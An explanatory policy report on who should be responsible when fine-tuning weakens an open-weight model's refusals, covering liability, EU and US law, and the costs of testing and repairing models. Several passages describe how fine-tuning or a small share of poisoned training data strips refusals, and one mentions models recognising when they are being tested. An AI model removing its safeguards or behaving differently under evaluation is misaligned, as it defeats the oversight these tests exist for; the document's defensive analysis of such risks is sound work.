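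The regulation does contain a duty that works for both. Each business that supplies one of these chemicals must tell the next business about the rules that apply to it, so that sellers can rely on information from their suppliers. The rules therefore bind the whole supply chain as well as the manufacturer, and they depend on everyone in it knowing about them. Under the earlier regulation, some sellers were unaware of their obligations and others did not carry out the checks. AI developers would have the same difficulty reaching hobbyists who download a model without reading its description.

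### Foresight, overreach and market power

An original developer can discover that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals by testing with any collection of everyday instructions, without foreseeing that someone will build a legal chatbot or a story-writing model. Critics are right that developers cannot foresee everything others will do with their models, and this is a good reason not to make them answer for every outcome. Specialist harms are harder for them to test for. Alibaba is unlikely to know which answers would be unsafe for a Japanese patient, so the team making a medical version would still have to test for those answers.

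A developer held responsible for other people's modifications might forbid them. Williams and colleagues take this risk seriously, and hosted services show how even moderate caution can hurt honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer insisted that a rejected training file contained nothing improper and complained that the company had not explained its decision. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced an acceptable model now produced one that failed, with every setting unchanged. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. These are only individual complaints, but a small firm could lose weeks of work this way. A duty limited to reasonable testing and disclosure would give developers less reason to ban modification than full liability would.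 A law could also require hosts to explain rejections and hear appeals.

Close monitoring creates a privacy problem, particularly if developers store customers' conversations for long periods to prove compliance. OpenAI already sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, warns organisations that repeatedly send dangerous ones, and cuts off those that continue, usually after seven days. Businesses can attach an anonymised identifier to each user so that OpenAI blocks that person instead of the whole company, but it cannot currently unblock an identifier. Testing the model is less intrusive. Microsoft says that its safety evaluation does not store the customer's training data and keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. Such a test would catch weakened refusals in a clinic's chatbot without anyone reading patients' messages, but it could not catch a customer who passes and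 misuses the model afterwards.

The objection about market power is harder to answer. If the law makes original developers responsible for vetting, they can decide who may build on their models, and some of those people will be competitors. Smaller developers would also have to pay for testing that the largest companies already do. Placing the duties on fine-tuners wouldn't avoid this problem, because Williams and colleagues expect compliance costs to drive some start-ups out of the market. Disclosure duties carry less of this risk than vetting, since they give fine-tuners information without giving anyone a veto. Hedlin suggests that the US government could promise to pay American companies that build open-weight models meeting set standards of performance and safety, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. That would help poorer American developers, but not foreign ones such as Alibaba.

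## The case for regulating use instead of models

Some critics would give neither fine-tuners nor original developers any new duties in advance. They think the law should act when someone uses a model or when that use harms someone. A person who sends a fraudulent email would be liable for fraud, and a company whose chatbot injured a customer would pay for the injury, whether or not anyone had fine-tuned the model.

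### What a model cannot know

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is close and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. The only way to stop a model writing phishing emails is to stop it writing emails, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email scanners and lists of blocked websites. They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of what a would-be attacker has to ask is ordinary biology, and the hard parts are obtaining the materials, growing the cells and spreading the result.

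If this is right, a fine-tuner who restores every lost refusal does little to prevent this kind of misuse, because the original model would have written the email too.

*AI safety is not a model property* is mainly about misuse, and it allows exceptions. It says models should refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whoever asks for them. It also sets aside cases where people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice, and says that studying the model makes sense there. Many small fine-tuners face that risk. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which takes case-by-case judgement. This seems right for fine-tuning. The models that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on everyday data began to answer requests for malware that they had previously refused, and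 some of those requests were plainly harmful even without context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of open models may also be out of date. They reported that open models added little risk beyond that of the tools attackers already had for finding software flaws, but added substantial risk of nonconsensual intimate images. Open models have improved a great deal since. According to CBS News, Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 consistently beats some leading closed models in certain categories, so someone would need to repeat the comparison for hacking.

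Regulating use would also burden some small firms. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A start-up that runs its own fine-tuned chatbot would therefore have to monitor its customers' conversations for as long as the service ran, which could cost more than testing the model once. A hobbyist who only uploads weights would not have this duty.

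### California's exemption for open software

In *Supporting Openness & Safety* (September 2026), Derek Slater objects that lawmakers tend to picture a single company that makes a product, distributes it and controls what happens to it afterwards. He does not want to exempt open development from regulation, but he thinks duties should match a person's actual knowledge and control instead of requiring developers to police what others do with their work.

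His main example is a California law about children's ages, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025. It requires operating system providers to ask for the user's age when setting up an account and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some versions have no central user accounts. The law also appeared to bind people who had only contributed code to someone else's system.

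After Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to California's age-verification law, the legislator who wrote it proposed an amendment exempting anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law* (2026) reports that the state senate passed the amendment 39 to 0 and that the law still covers Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amendment on 10 September, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Suite Of Bills Advancing Child Online-safety Push* (2026).

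The case supports Slater's claim that lawmakers can fix a badly aimed rule without dropping its purpose, but it is a weaker precedent for fine-tuning. Exempting Linux did little to weaken California's law, because few children set up their phones with it, whereas an equivalent exemption for AI would cover the models whose refusals are easiest to remove. The amendment also depends on the licence, which is a poor proxy for knowledge and control. A large company could qualify by choosing the right licence, while a hobbyist could be excluded because the base model came with restrictions. Even for operating systems, it is not always clear what qualifies. Tom's Hardware could not say whether the exemption covers SteamOS, which combines open-source components with a proprietary games program.

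Slater's own principle may support a modest duty on fine-tuners. A Linux volunteer cannot collect users' ages when there are no user accounts, but a fine-tuner controls the training run and can compare the model's answers before and after it. A duty based only on what the fine-tuner already knew would reward people for not testing, so lawmakers would also have to consider what a cheap test would have shown. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places lighter duties on the organisations it calls open-source stewards.

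### The July 2026 letter

Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026 had 25 signatories at launch, including NVIDIA and Palantir (Lichtenberg, 2026), and more than 250 within two weeks. The signatories ask the US government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want protections tied to harms that have actually happened.

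That last request comes closest to a use-based rule, though the letter does not specify who should be responsible for a fine-tuned model. A duty to run a basic test would not prohibit open weights, and the public testing tools that the signatories want would make the test cheaper. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a government ban or limits, which would explain why it includes so little about smaller duties.

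Besides Microsoft and NVIDIA, the signatories include cloud companies such as Amazon and CoreWeave, which rent out the machines that run open models; Hugging Face, which hosts the models; Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software; and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that American states should regulate harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination, because start-ups and open-source developers have the fewest ways to avoid compliance costs. The firm would gain from lighter rules, but its point about costs is still plausible.

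Not every signatory fits this pattern. As Axios notes, Google and OpenAI signed although they sell mostly closed models, and so did non-profit groups such as EleutherAI and Mozilla. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had already objected to a 2024 California bill on advanced models by comparing such models to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison fits a criminal misusing a general tool better than it fits a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose, because the patient has done nothing wrong and the product wrote the answer.

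Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed one of the letter's central claims, that open weights help people develop safeguards. CBS News quotes him as saying the opposite seemed at least as likely.

### Five threats and four layers

Gomes also opposes restricting access to open weights, but he doesn't conclude that the law should deal only with use. His table, reworded here, lists five threats and matches each to measures at four layers.

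| Threat | Hardware | Software | Institutions | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals by fine-tuning | Chips that log training runs; limits on unlogged computing | Tests before release and after modification | Required red-teaming; norms for release | Product liability for those who deploy modified models |
| Copying a model or its abilities | Secure areas of a chip that hide the weights | Watermarks and fingerprints | Registries of origin; licensing | Liability for infringing intellectual property |
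| Secret large-scale deployment | Chips that prove what they are running | Metering and monitoring | Audits and reporting | Liability for platforms that host unverified deployments |
| Evading sanctions | Limits on where chips work | None listed | Enforcing export controls | Penalties for suppliers and intermediaries |
| Large-scale misuse for weapons or hacking | Limits on unlogged computing | Output filters; limits on use | International standards; incident reports | Civil and criminal liability for foreseeable harm |

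Gomes argues that each layer covers gaps in the others. Liability, for example, gives companies a reason to be careful but does not deal with non-commercial misuse. He relies most on hardware, because he thinks software safeguards are too easy to remove and restricting access does more harm than good. His hardware proposal looks weak for fine-tuning, though, because he would start by having chips log only training runs above a set amount of computing, and he notes that removing a model's refusals takes a negligible amount. For a small fine-tuner, the useful parts of the first row are the test after modification and the liability for deployment, and the test is an advance duty.

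### A support chatbot that gives dangerous advice

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a Qwen model on old customer-service conversations and sells it to an online pharmacy as a support chatbot. A customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. The chatbot says yes, but the combination can cause serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital. She could sue the start-up and the pharmacy, and could try to sue Alibaba, which made the base model.

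In a negligence claim, she would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury. The start-up's defence is weak because it knew that a pharmacy's customers would ask about medicines, and it could have tested such questions or made the chatbot pass them to a pharmacist. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain that the law does not hold people responsible for every failure of a machine they use, and that responsibility depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took. The start-up needed only to foresee wrong answers about medicines in general, so it would not help to argue that nobody could have predicted that particular one. Published experiments on fine-tuning make it increasingly hard to claim ignorance of the general risk.

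The claim against Alibaba would be much harder to prove. She would have to show that Alibaba was careless and that this, rather than the start-up's training, led to the answer. Reed and colleagues describe why this problem is common. No single firm in the chain fully understands the system, and a fault may arise only when one firm's work is combined with another's.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) would help her. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every care, so she would need to prove only the defect, her injury and the link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the link once she shows that it is likely.

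The start-up would count as the manufacturer of the chatbot it sells. Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. A firm that sold only the fine-tuned model could therefore be liable, though it might dispute whether its changes were substantial. The pharmacy would more likely face a negligence claim.

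The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the start-up had used a medical model that a hobbyist had uploaded for free, the hobbyist would probably be exempt, though a model whose licence restricts its use might not qualify as free and open-source software. The start-up would still be liable for the whole chatbot, including faults inherited from the model, so it has a strong reason to test whatever it downloads.

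Liability under the Directive is also hard on start-ups, and may be harsher than advance rules for the small fine-tuners who prefer it. A testing duty ends when the firm has run the tests, but under the Directive a firm that ran every reasonable test can still owe damages for a flaw it had no practical way of finding.

American law is less settled. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes courts applying product liability, agency law and other legal theories to AI companies, and at least one decision treated an entire chatbot as a product. Hilbert proposes that courts trace the human decisions behind an output, from the choice of training goal to monitoring after release, and divide liability by how specific each person's intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. The start-up in the example made decisions about both training and deployment, so it would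 probably bear a large share of the liability.

### Objections to waiting for harm

Liability applies only after an injury. As its supporters argue, the prospect of a lawsuit makes companies careful beforehand if they know about the risk and have assets to lose. But in the typical accidental case, the fine-tuner doesn't know that harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective at managing risk when AI systems act on their own, and they want regulators to intervene earlier. Microsoft funded their work, which covered online platforms, data protection and financial services rather than small fine-tuners. Their reason still applies here, because people take few precautions against risks they don't know about.

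Proving who caused a harm is easier for fine-tuning than for AI in general. Hilbert lists four gaps in current law: proving fault inside an opaque model, dividing blame among many contributors, harms that appear only after deployment, and slow remedies. In the pharmacy case, an expert could ask the base model and the fine-tuned one the customer's question many times each. If the base model reliably warned about bleeding and the fine-tuned one didn't, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause. But this works only if the start-up kept the conversation and the exact version of the model. A two-person company may well keep neither unless a rule requires it, so even a system built on liability needs a small duty to keep these records from the start.

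Many hobbyists couldn't pay serious damages even if a court ordered them to. The usual reply is that the law can instead pursue whoever causes harm with a hobbyist's free model, such as a firm that sells it or a criminal who uses it. That works for the pharmacy chatbot, but someone who downloads a hobbyist's medical model, runs it at home and follows its advice has no seller to sue. Start-ups can also go bankrupt before paying. Compulsory insurance would help, and Hilbert suggests borrowing from environmental, vaccine and financial regulation. The American vaccine scheme pays injured people from a tax on each dose without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund for AI would need someone to tax, most obviously the original developers and large hosts.

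### Voluntary guidance

Governments can also publish guidance and wait. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended roughly this for open models. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, a law firm's summary, describes a plan to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act. The plan includes no immediate regulation but keeps the option of restricting some powerful models later.

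Guidance suits small fine-tuners because they can learn about the problem from it without being threatened with penalties. It can also gain some legal force, because a court deciding whether a start-up took reasonable care may consider what the guidance recommended. If that included a free ten-minute test, a firm that skipped it would have trouble defending itself.

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if somebody is gathering it. Hilbert writes that no system yet tracks the harms AI causes, so any count is a minimum. A government that chose to wait would need to set up incident reporting at the start and require each report to record which model was involved and whether anyone had fine-tuned it.

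## What it costs a small team to test a fine-tuned model

Checking whether fine-tuning has weakened a chat model's refusals costs about $13 in computing and fees if a small team automates everything. Having someone check the results adds about two days of work. Testing costs rise steeply if the model can use tools or might contain dangerous knowledge. Legal paperwork can cost more than all the testing, but mainly for products that the law classifies as high-risk.

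### A worked budget

Suppose a start-up has fine-tuned a small open-weight model and wants to know whether it still refuses harmful requests. The start-up collects five answers to each of 2,000 test prompts, or 10,000 in all, because a model that refuses once may comply on the next try. It then does the same with the original model for comparison.

Generating the answers is cheap. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices an hour on an A10, a modest data-centre graphics processor, at $1.50. If the processor produces 500 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each take about 1.7 hours and cost $2.50. A hobbyist with a gaming card pays only for electricity.

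A judge model usually grades the answers by reading each one and deciding whether it complied. If the judge reads 1,500 tokens per answer, including the grading rules, and writes 100, it reads 15 million tokens and writes one million for each set of 10,000 answers. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists September 2026 prices for Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, of $0.22 per million tokens read and $0.88 per million written, so the grading would cost $4.18. It would cost $100 with Claude Opus 4.7, which *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists at $5 and $25. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured costs of between $0.37 and $4.11 per 1,000 items for three general-purpose judges. The Qwen cost of about $0.42 per 1,000 answers is near the bottom of that range, and the Opus cost of $10 is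 well above it.

People cost far more. The table assumes one minute per answer at $50 an hour, somewhat above the €40 that the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) uses for information services.

| Item | Fine-tuned model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | $2.50 | $5 |
| Grading with Qwen3-235B | $4 | $8 |
| Grading with Claude Opus 4.7 | $100 | $200 |
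| A person reading 5% of the answers | 8 hours, $420 | 17 hours, $830 |
| A person reading every answer | 167 hours, $8,300 | 333 hours, $16,700 |

Setting up the first test might take another day or two. The prompts cost nothing if the team uses a public set, and free software can run the test. Generating new prompts with a model is also affordable. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that a synthetic set covering 43 occupations, with at least 50 tasks for each, costs less than $1,000.

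### How small a change the test can detect

If a model wrongly answers a share *p* of harmful requests, a test with *n* prompts measures that share to within roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

in 95 tests out of 100. With a true rate of 5%, the margin is about one percentage point for 2,000 prompts and three points for 200. (The five answers to each prompt resemble one another too much to count as separate evidence.) The margin on the difference between two models is wider, at about 1.4 points and 4.3 points, although asking both models the same questions narrows it somewhat.

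A 200-prompt test would therefore catch a rise as large as the nearly 39 points that Guo and colleagues found in a low-rank Llama model, but it could easily miss the average rise of 3.3 points in Paramkusham's experiments. A sensible team might use the short test after every training run, for a little over a dollar, and keep the long one for releases.

Researchers have shortened some tests much further. Hugging Face describes how they cut MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. A test that short can estimate overall ability, but it usually misses rare failures. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one in every thousand requests has about a 90% chance of giving none in 100 prompts.

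No number of test prompts can fully establish how a model will behave, so a good result only predicts how it will respond to prompts that weren't tested. Spelda and Stritecky compare testing a language model with testing software, where even a simple program can run in too many different ways for anyone to try them all.

### What a cheap test leaves out

A model fine-tuned on English data and tested in English may behave differently when a customer writes in Polish. Running the automated test again in Polish costs another $13 or so, plus translation. Someone who reads Polish also has to check the judge, and a three-person company may not have such a person.

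**Long conversations.** A model may refuse a request at the start of a conversation and give in after twenty messages. Testing for this costs more because the model rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If every exchange adds 400 tokens, the model reads about 84,000 tokens over a conversation of 20 exchanges, and 168 million over 2,000 such conversations. That costs about $37 at Qwen3-235B's price and $840 at Claude Opus 4.7's, though providers charge less for text the model has just read. Grading remains cheap. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), one grading pass over 150 items from a multi-turn benchmark with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.76. Writing realistic conversations is the larger job, since most public sets of harmful questions contain single requests.

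**Tool use.** A model that can send emails or run code can do harm without writing anything a refusal test would flag. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents, models that write and run code over many steps, succeed in doing something harmful. Building its 150 tests cost $1,224, or $8.16 each. Running the agents accounted for 70% of the cost and the judge for less than 4%. In the chat test, by contrast, the judge costs more than generating the answers.

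The high published prices for agent tests are mostly for large commercial models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one pass through a single software-engineering benchmark cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) puts a run of OSWorld, a test of models that operate a computer, at up to thousands of dollars per model. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that Cybench, a hacking test, cost $197 with GPT-4.5 and $2.26 with the open-weight Llama-3.2-90B. Testing a small fine-tuned model would usually cost close to the lower figure, though a fine-tune of a very large open-weight model would cost more.

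Agents are also less consistent, so one run is not enough. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. An agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of that benchmark. Safety tests can mislead in a similar way, because a model that fine-tuning has made worse at using tools will complete fewer harmful tasks and look safer than it is.

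**Dangerous knowledge.** A refusal test measures whether a model is willing to help, not how useful its help would be. Cheap public tests can give a rough warning. A security company could run Cybench on its model before and after fine-tuning for a few dollars, and a large jump in its score would be a reason to look more closely. A small jump would be only weak evidence that fine-tuning had not made the model more dangerous, because the model might have learned skills that Cybench does not cover.

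Closer testing requires specialists. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the evaluation company EquiStamp says a client wanted a harder hacking benchmark built on unpublished software flaws. Information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Very few fine-tuners would need such a test. Axios also quotes a former researcher at the evaluation group METR who says that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. That is mainly a worry with the most capable models.

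**Mistakes by the judge.** *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that a specialised judge costing about a cent per 1,000 items made mistakes in the same places as general-purpose models costing far more. Two judges that agree may therefore both be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judge models, distinguishes consistency from correctness, since a judge may give the same wrong verdict every time it sees an answer.

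*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a method worth copying for checking whether an AI judge's verdicts are consistent. Each judge graded every item three times with identical instructions and five times with reworded ones. Doing this for 200 answers takes 1,600 gradings, which would cost about 70 cents with Qwen3-235B. Some gradings may be unusable. In the study, 55 of the 300 items given to Google's Gemini-3-Flash had to be discarded because the software couldn't read the replies.

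Grading both models with the same judge cancels some of its errors, but only if it makes them equally often on both. Fine-tuning changes how a model phrases its answers, including refusals, and even a curly apostrophe caused errors in Paramkusham's scoring, so someone should read a sample of the answers. If that person disagrees with the judge on 5% of 500 answers, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 3% and 7%. A purely random sample would consist mostly of refusals, so it makes sense to read most of the answers the judge marked as harmful, then a random selection of the rest.

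The test questions may be faulty too. Using an AI auditor to check a 500-task agent benchmark costs $200 to $400, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. That is many times the price of running the automated refusal test, so a small team is better off choosing a benchmark others have already checked.

### Specialists and outside red-teamers

Published fees for outside red-teaming are scarce, so wages are the best guide. Two people working for a week at $50 an hour would cost $4,000, before their employer adds overheads and profit. The Commission estimates that outside verification of some high-risk AI systems costs €3,000 to €7,500, which is in the same range, although verification may involve checking documents more than attacking the model.

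A test written by professionals costs more. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* estimates that OpenAI spent about $566,000 on GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks for 44 occupations. That is about $12,900 per occupation for 30 tasks, each reviewed five times, and the estimate is probably too low. The per-occupation figure is a fair guide to what a medical start-up would pay clinicians to write and check a small set of questions. Specialists in biological weapons are scarcer and would presumably charge more than average wages.

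Spending more on tests will not by itself give a small team a complete answer about its model's risks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, including a group on how to test a model for the risks that other people's modifications create. An outside expert could find more faults than an automated test, but could not certify that none remain.

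### A hobbyist, a university group and a start-up

The burden of these costs depends on the fine-tuner's budget. The next table uses three assumed annual budgets: $500 for a hobbyist, $20,000 for a university group's computing and outside help, and $1 million for a ten-person start-up, mostly for salaries. The refusal tests cover both the original and fine-tuned models, while the tool tests cover only the fine-tuned one.

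| Level of testing | Price | Hobbyist | University group | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated refusal test, cheap judge | $13 | 3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Refusal test, expensive judge, 17 hours of reading | $205 in fees, $830 in staff time | 41%, plus 17 unpaid hours | 5% | 0.1% |
| Eight agent benchmarks, run once | $800 | 160% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| Eight agent benchmarks, run eight times | $6,400 | 13 times the budget | 32% | 0.6% |
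| Expert-written test in one field | $12,900 | 26 times the budget | 65% | 1.3% |

The hobbyist can afford the first row, and can get most of what the second row covers by using the cheap judge and reading the sample unpaid. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), by an unfunded researcher, tested six models on a guessing game for $363, plus about $68 for pilots and discarded runs. The study cost less than a day of a researcher's time at commercial rates. Time was a tighter limit than money, since the slowest model took 25 hours. The agent rows overstate the hobbyist's costs if the model is small, for the reason given above, but the hobbyist cannot afford the expert-written test at any model size.

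A university group can test one model more easily than it can run the comparisons it needs for publication. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that rising evaluation prices can be hard on small academic groups, particularly when a study involves many models or several benchmarks. Students can read the models' answers at no extra charge, but that takes time away from their research.

The start-up's small shares cover only one release. If it releases a new version every month and repeats the second row each time, it spends about $12,500 a year, or 1.2% of its budget. The 17 hours would also come from the same few engineers who build the product. Even so, a firm that can pay ten people can afford to test whether its model has stopped refusing, though this doesn't show that it can afford the repair.

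### Legal and documentation work

In Europe, most small fine-tuners will have to do much less paperwork than the headline figures suggest. The AI Act places its heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models and of high-risk systems. Under Commission guidance, a fine-tuner becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses about a third of the original training compute. The law firm Skadden (2025) says companies will rarely reach that threshold.

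That spares them a lot of staff time. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, a memo from December 2023, assumed that one general-purpose model would need five full-time staff for three months, which is an eighth of a ten-person company's working year. The memo was about cutting-edge models and came before the final law.

High-risk systems are the more realistic worry for a start-up. Whether a product is high-risk depends on what it is for. The Brussels think tank CEPS gives the example of education, where a system that assesses students or decides who gets a place is high-risk. A homework tutor that does neither would not be. The Commission expects 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The table shows the main official estimates and the CEPS figure for a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for keeping a product up to standard.

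| Cost | Estimate | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching staff about AI | Up to €1,000 a year on average | Any company that supplies or uses AI, though the Commission proposed dropping the duty |
| Registering a system | €100 | Providers of systems in high-risk areas |
| Reporting a cybersecurity incident | €440 per report | Firms under EU cybersecurity rules |
| Meeting the high-risk rules | Up to about €10,000 | High-risk providers that already follow standard procedures |
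| Outside verification | €3,000 to €7,500 | Some high-risk providers |
| New quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year | High-risk providers that have none |

The registration and incident figures also give a rough idea of what similar duties on fine-tuners would cost. Williams and colleagues suggest that the law could require some fine-tuners to report incidents. At these prices, a start-up could easily afford to do that and to register a model. For a hobbyist, the main burden would be the time it takes.

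The larger figures are rough estimates. The Commission said in November 2025 that no reliable calculations of compliance costs existed, because most of the Act did not yet apply. Its €10,000 estimate dates from 2021. The Commission also calculated that costs would be about 34% higher without agreed technical standards, and the European bodies writing those standards had missed their August 2025 deadline. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

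*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites two older estimates, that the EU's AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI and that compliance costs a small firm €400,000. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% came from a study CEPS did for the Commission, and that it applies only to high-risk systems made by companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, had applied it to all spending on AI. CEPS suspects that the €400,000 came from adding a year's maintenance of a quality system to the highest estimate for setting one up.

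The two estimates differ mainly over whether to count the cost of that quality system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), whose author also wrote the rival study, defends including it, while Commission staff say they left it out because most companies making AI already have one. That may be true of a medical-device manufacturer, but probably not of a ten-person start-up that began by fine-tuning a chatbot. Setting one up would take between a fifth and a third of a €1 million annual budget. The Act lets microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, use a simplified system, and in 2025 the Commission proposed extending this to all small and medium-sized firms, which would include the ten-person start-up.

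Industry estimates are higher still. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that puts the annual cost at €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. The association's members would pay these costs, so it has a reason to estimate high. The gap between its figure and the Commission's probably also reflects different assumptions about what a company already has in place.

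### Whether fixed costs fall hardest on small firms

A fixed cost does not grow with the company. A $1,000 test takes 0.1% of a $1 million budget and 0.0001% of a $1 billion one, so a duty to run it will always burden the smaller firm more. The evidence on how much this matters in practice is more mixed than campaigners on either side suggest.

A 2023 study by Shikhar Singla estimated that regulation costs small American firms $9,093 per employee and large ones $5,246. *Champagne Regulations on a Beer Budget*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, cites the study but also reports modest effects on growth. When regulatory costs doubled, small firms shrank by 1.4% to 1.6% and large ones grew by 1.2% to 1.9%.

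European data-protection law had a similar effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies finding that the law reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1% and raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Small firms bore those costs, and large firms gained from the resulting market concentration.

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang measured the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance work. The share was highest in firms with around 500 employees, about 47% greater than in the smallest firms. It was also 18% greater than in large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*.

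In a Cato Institute brief, the researchers attribute this pattern to fixed costs and to rules that vary with firm size, and find no sign that uneven enforcement explains it. Large firms can spread the cost of specialists over more business, while the smallest face fewer requirements. So the finding does not show that tiny firms cope well with rules that apply regardless of size. A measure based on wages would also miss outside lawyers' fees and a founder's unpaid time on paperwork.

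Companies behave as if fixed costs matter. Research on more than 20,000 lobbying reports, described in ProMarket, found that larger firms were significantly more likely to lobby for tougher rules that impose fixed costs. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* points to the unusually large number of firms that stay just below the size at which they would lose regulatory relief.

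For fine-tuners, the size of the fixed cost matters more than the fact that it is fixed. A refusal test with a few hours of checking is unlikely to put a start-up out of business, but setting up a new quality management system could. A law requiring every fine-tuner to set up such a system would therefore harm small firms far more than a law requiring the test.

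## What it costs to repair a fine-tuned model

A team whose model fails a refusal test can discard it and retrain more lightly, for example with low-rank training on fewer examples. To keep what the model has learned, the team can instead try to repair its refusals. The computing for a repair often costs less than the refusal test. Obtaining what the repair requires is harder, as is making sure the repaired model hasn't started refusing ordinary customers' requests.

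A fine-tuner can protect a model's refusals before training by screening the data, during training by mixing in safety examples or penalising drift from the original model, and after training by correcting the weights. A customer of a hosted service usually controls only the data.

### Screening the data before training

A dataset scraped from the web or bought from a supplier may contain a few harmful examples, and a few are enough to make a model unsafe. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five models of three to eight billion parameters on everyday instructions, after replacing 1% of them with harmful ones. The models then answered 70% to 93% of a standard set of 300 harmful instructions.

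The same researchers built a risk detector that a fine-tuner could use as a filter. They collected about 11,000 labelled examples, ran the instructions through the original model, and recorded its internal state **h** just before it began to answer. They then fitted a simple classifier to those states:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the instruction is harmful, **w** and *b* are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Given one harmful and one harmless instruction, the detector ranked the harmful one higher more than 90% of the time. A fine-tuner could score every example in a new dataset with one pass through the model, then read those with the highest scores.

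Reading the examples a filter flags takes longer than scoring the dataset. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 100 harmful ones, and the filter catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. Reading the 585 flagged examples at a minute each would take about ten hours, and the ten harmful examples the filter missed would stay in the data.

Screening also does little about harmless data that weakens refusals, as Guo and colleagues found.

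### Penalising drift during training

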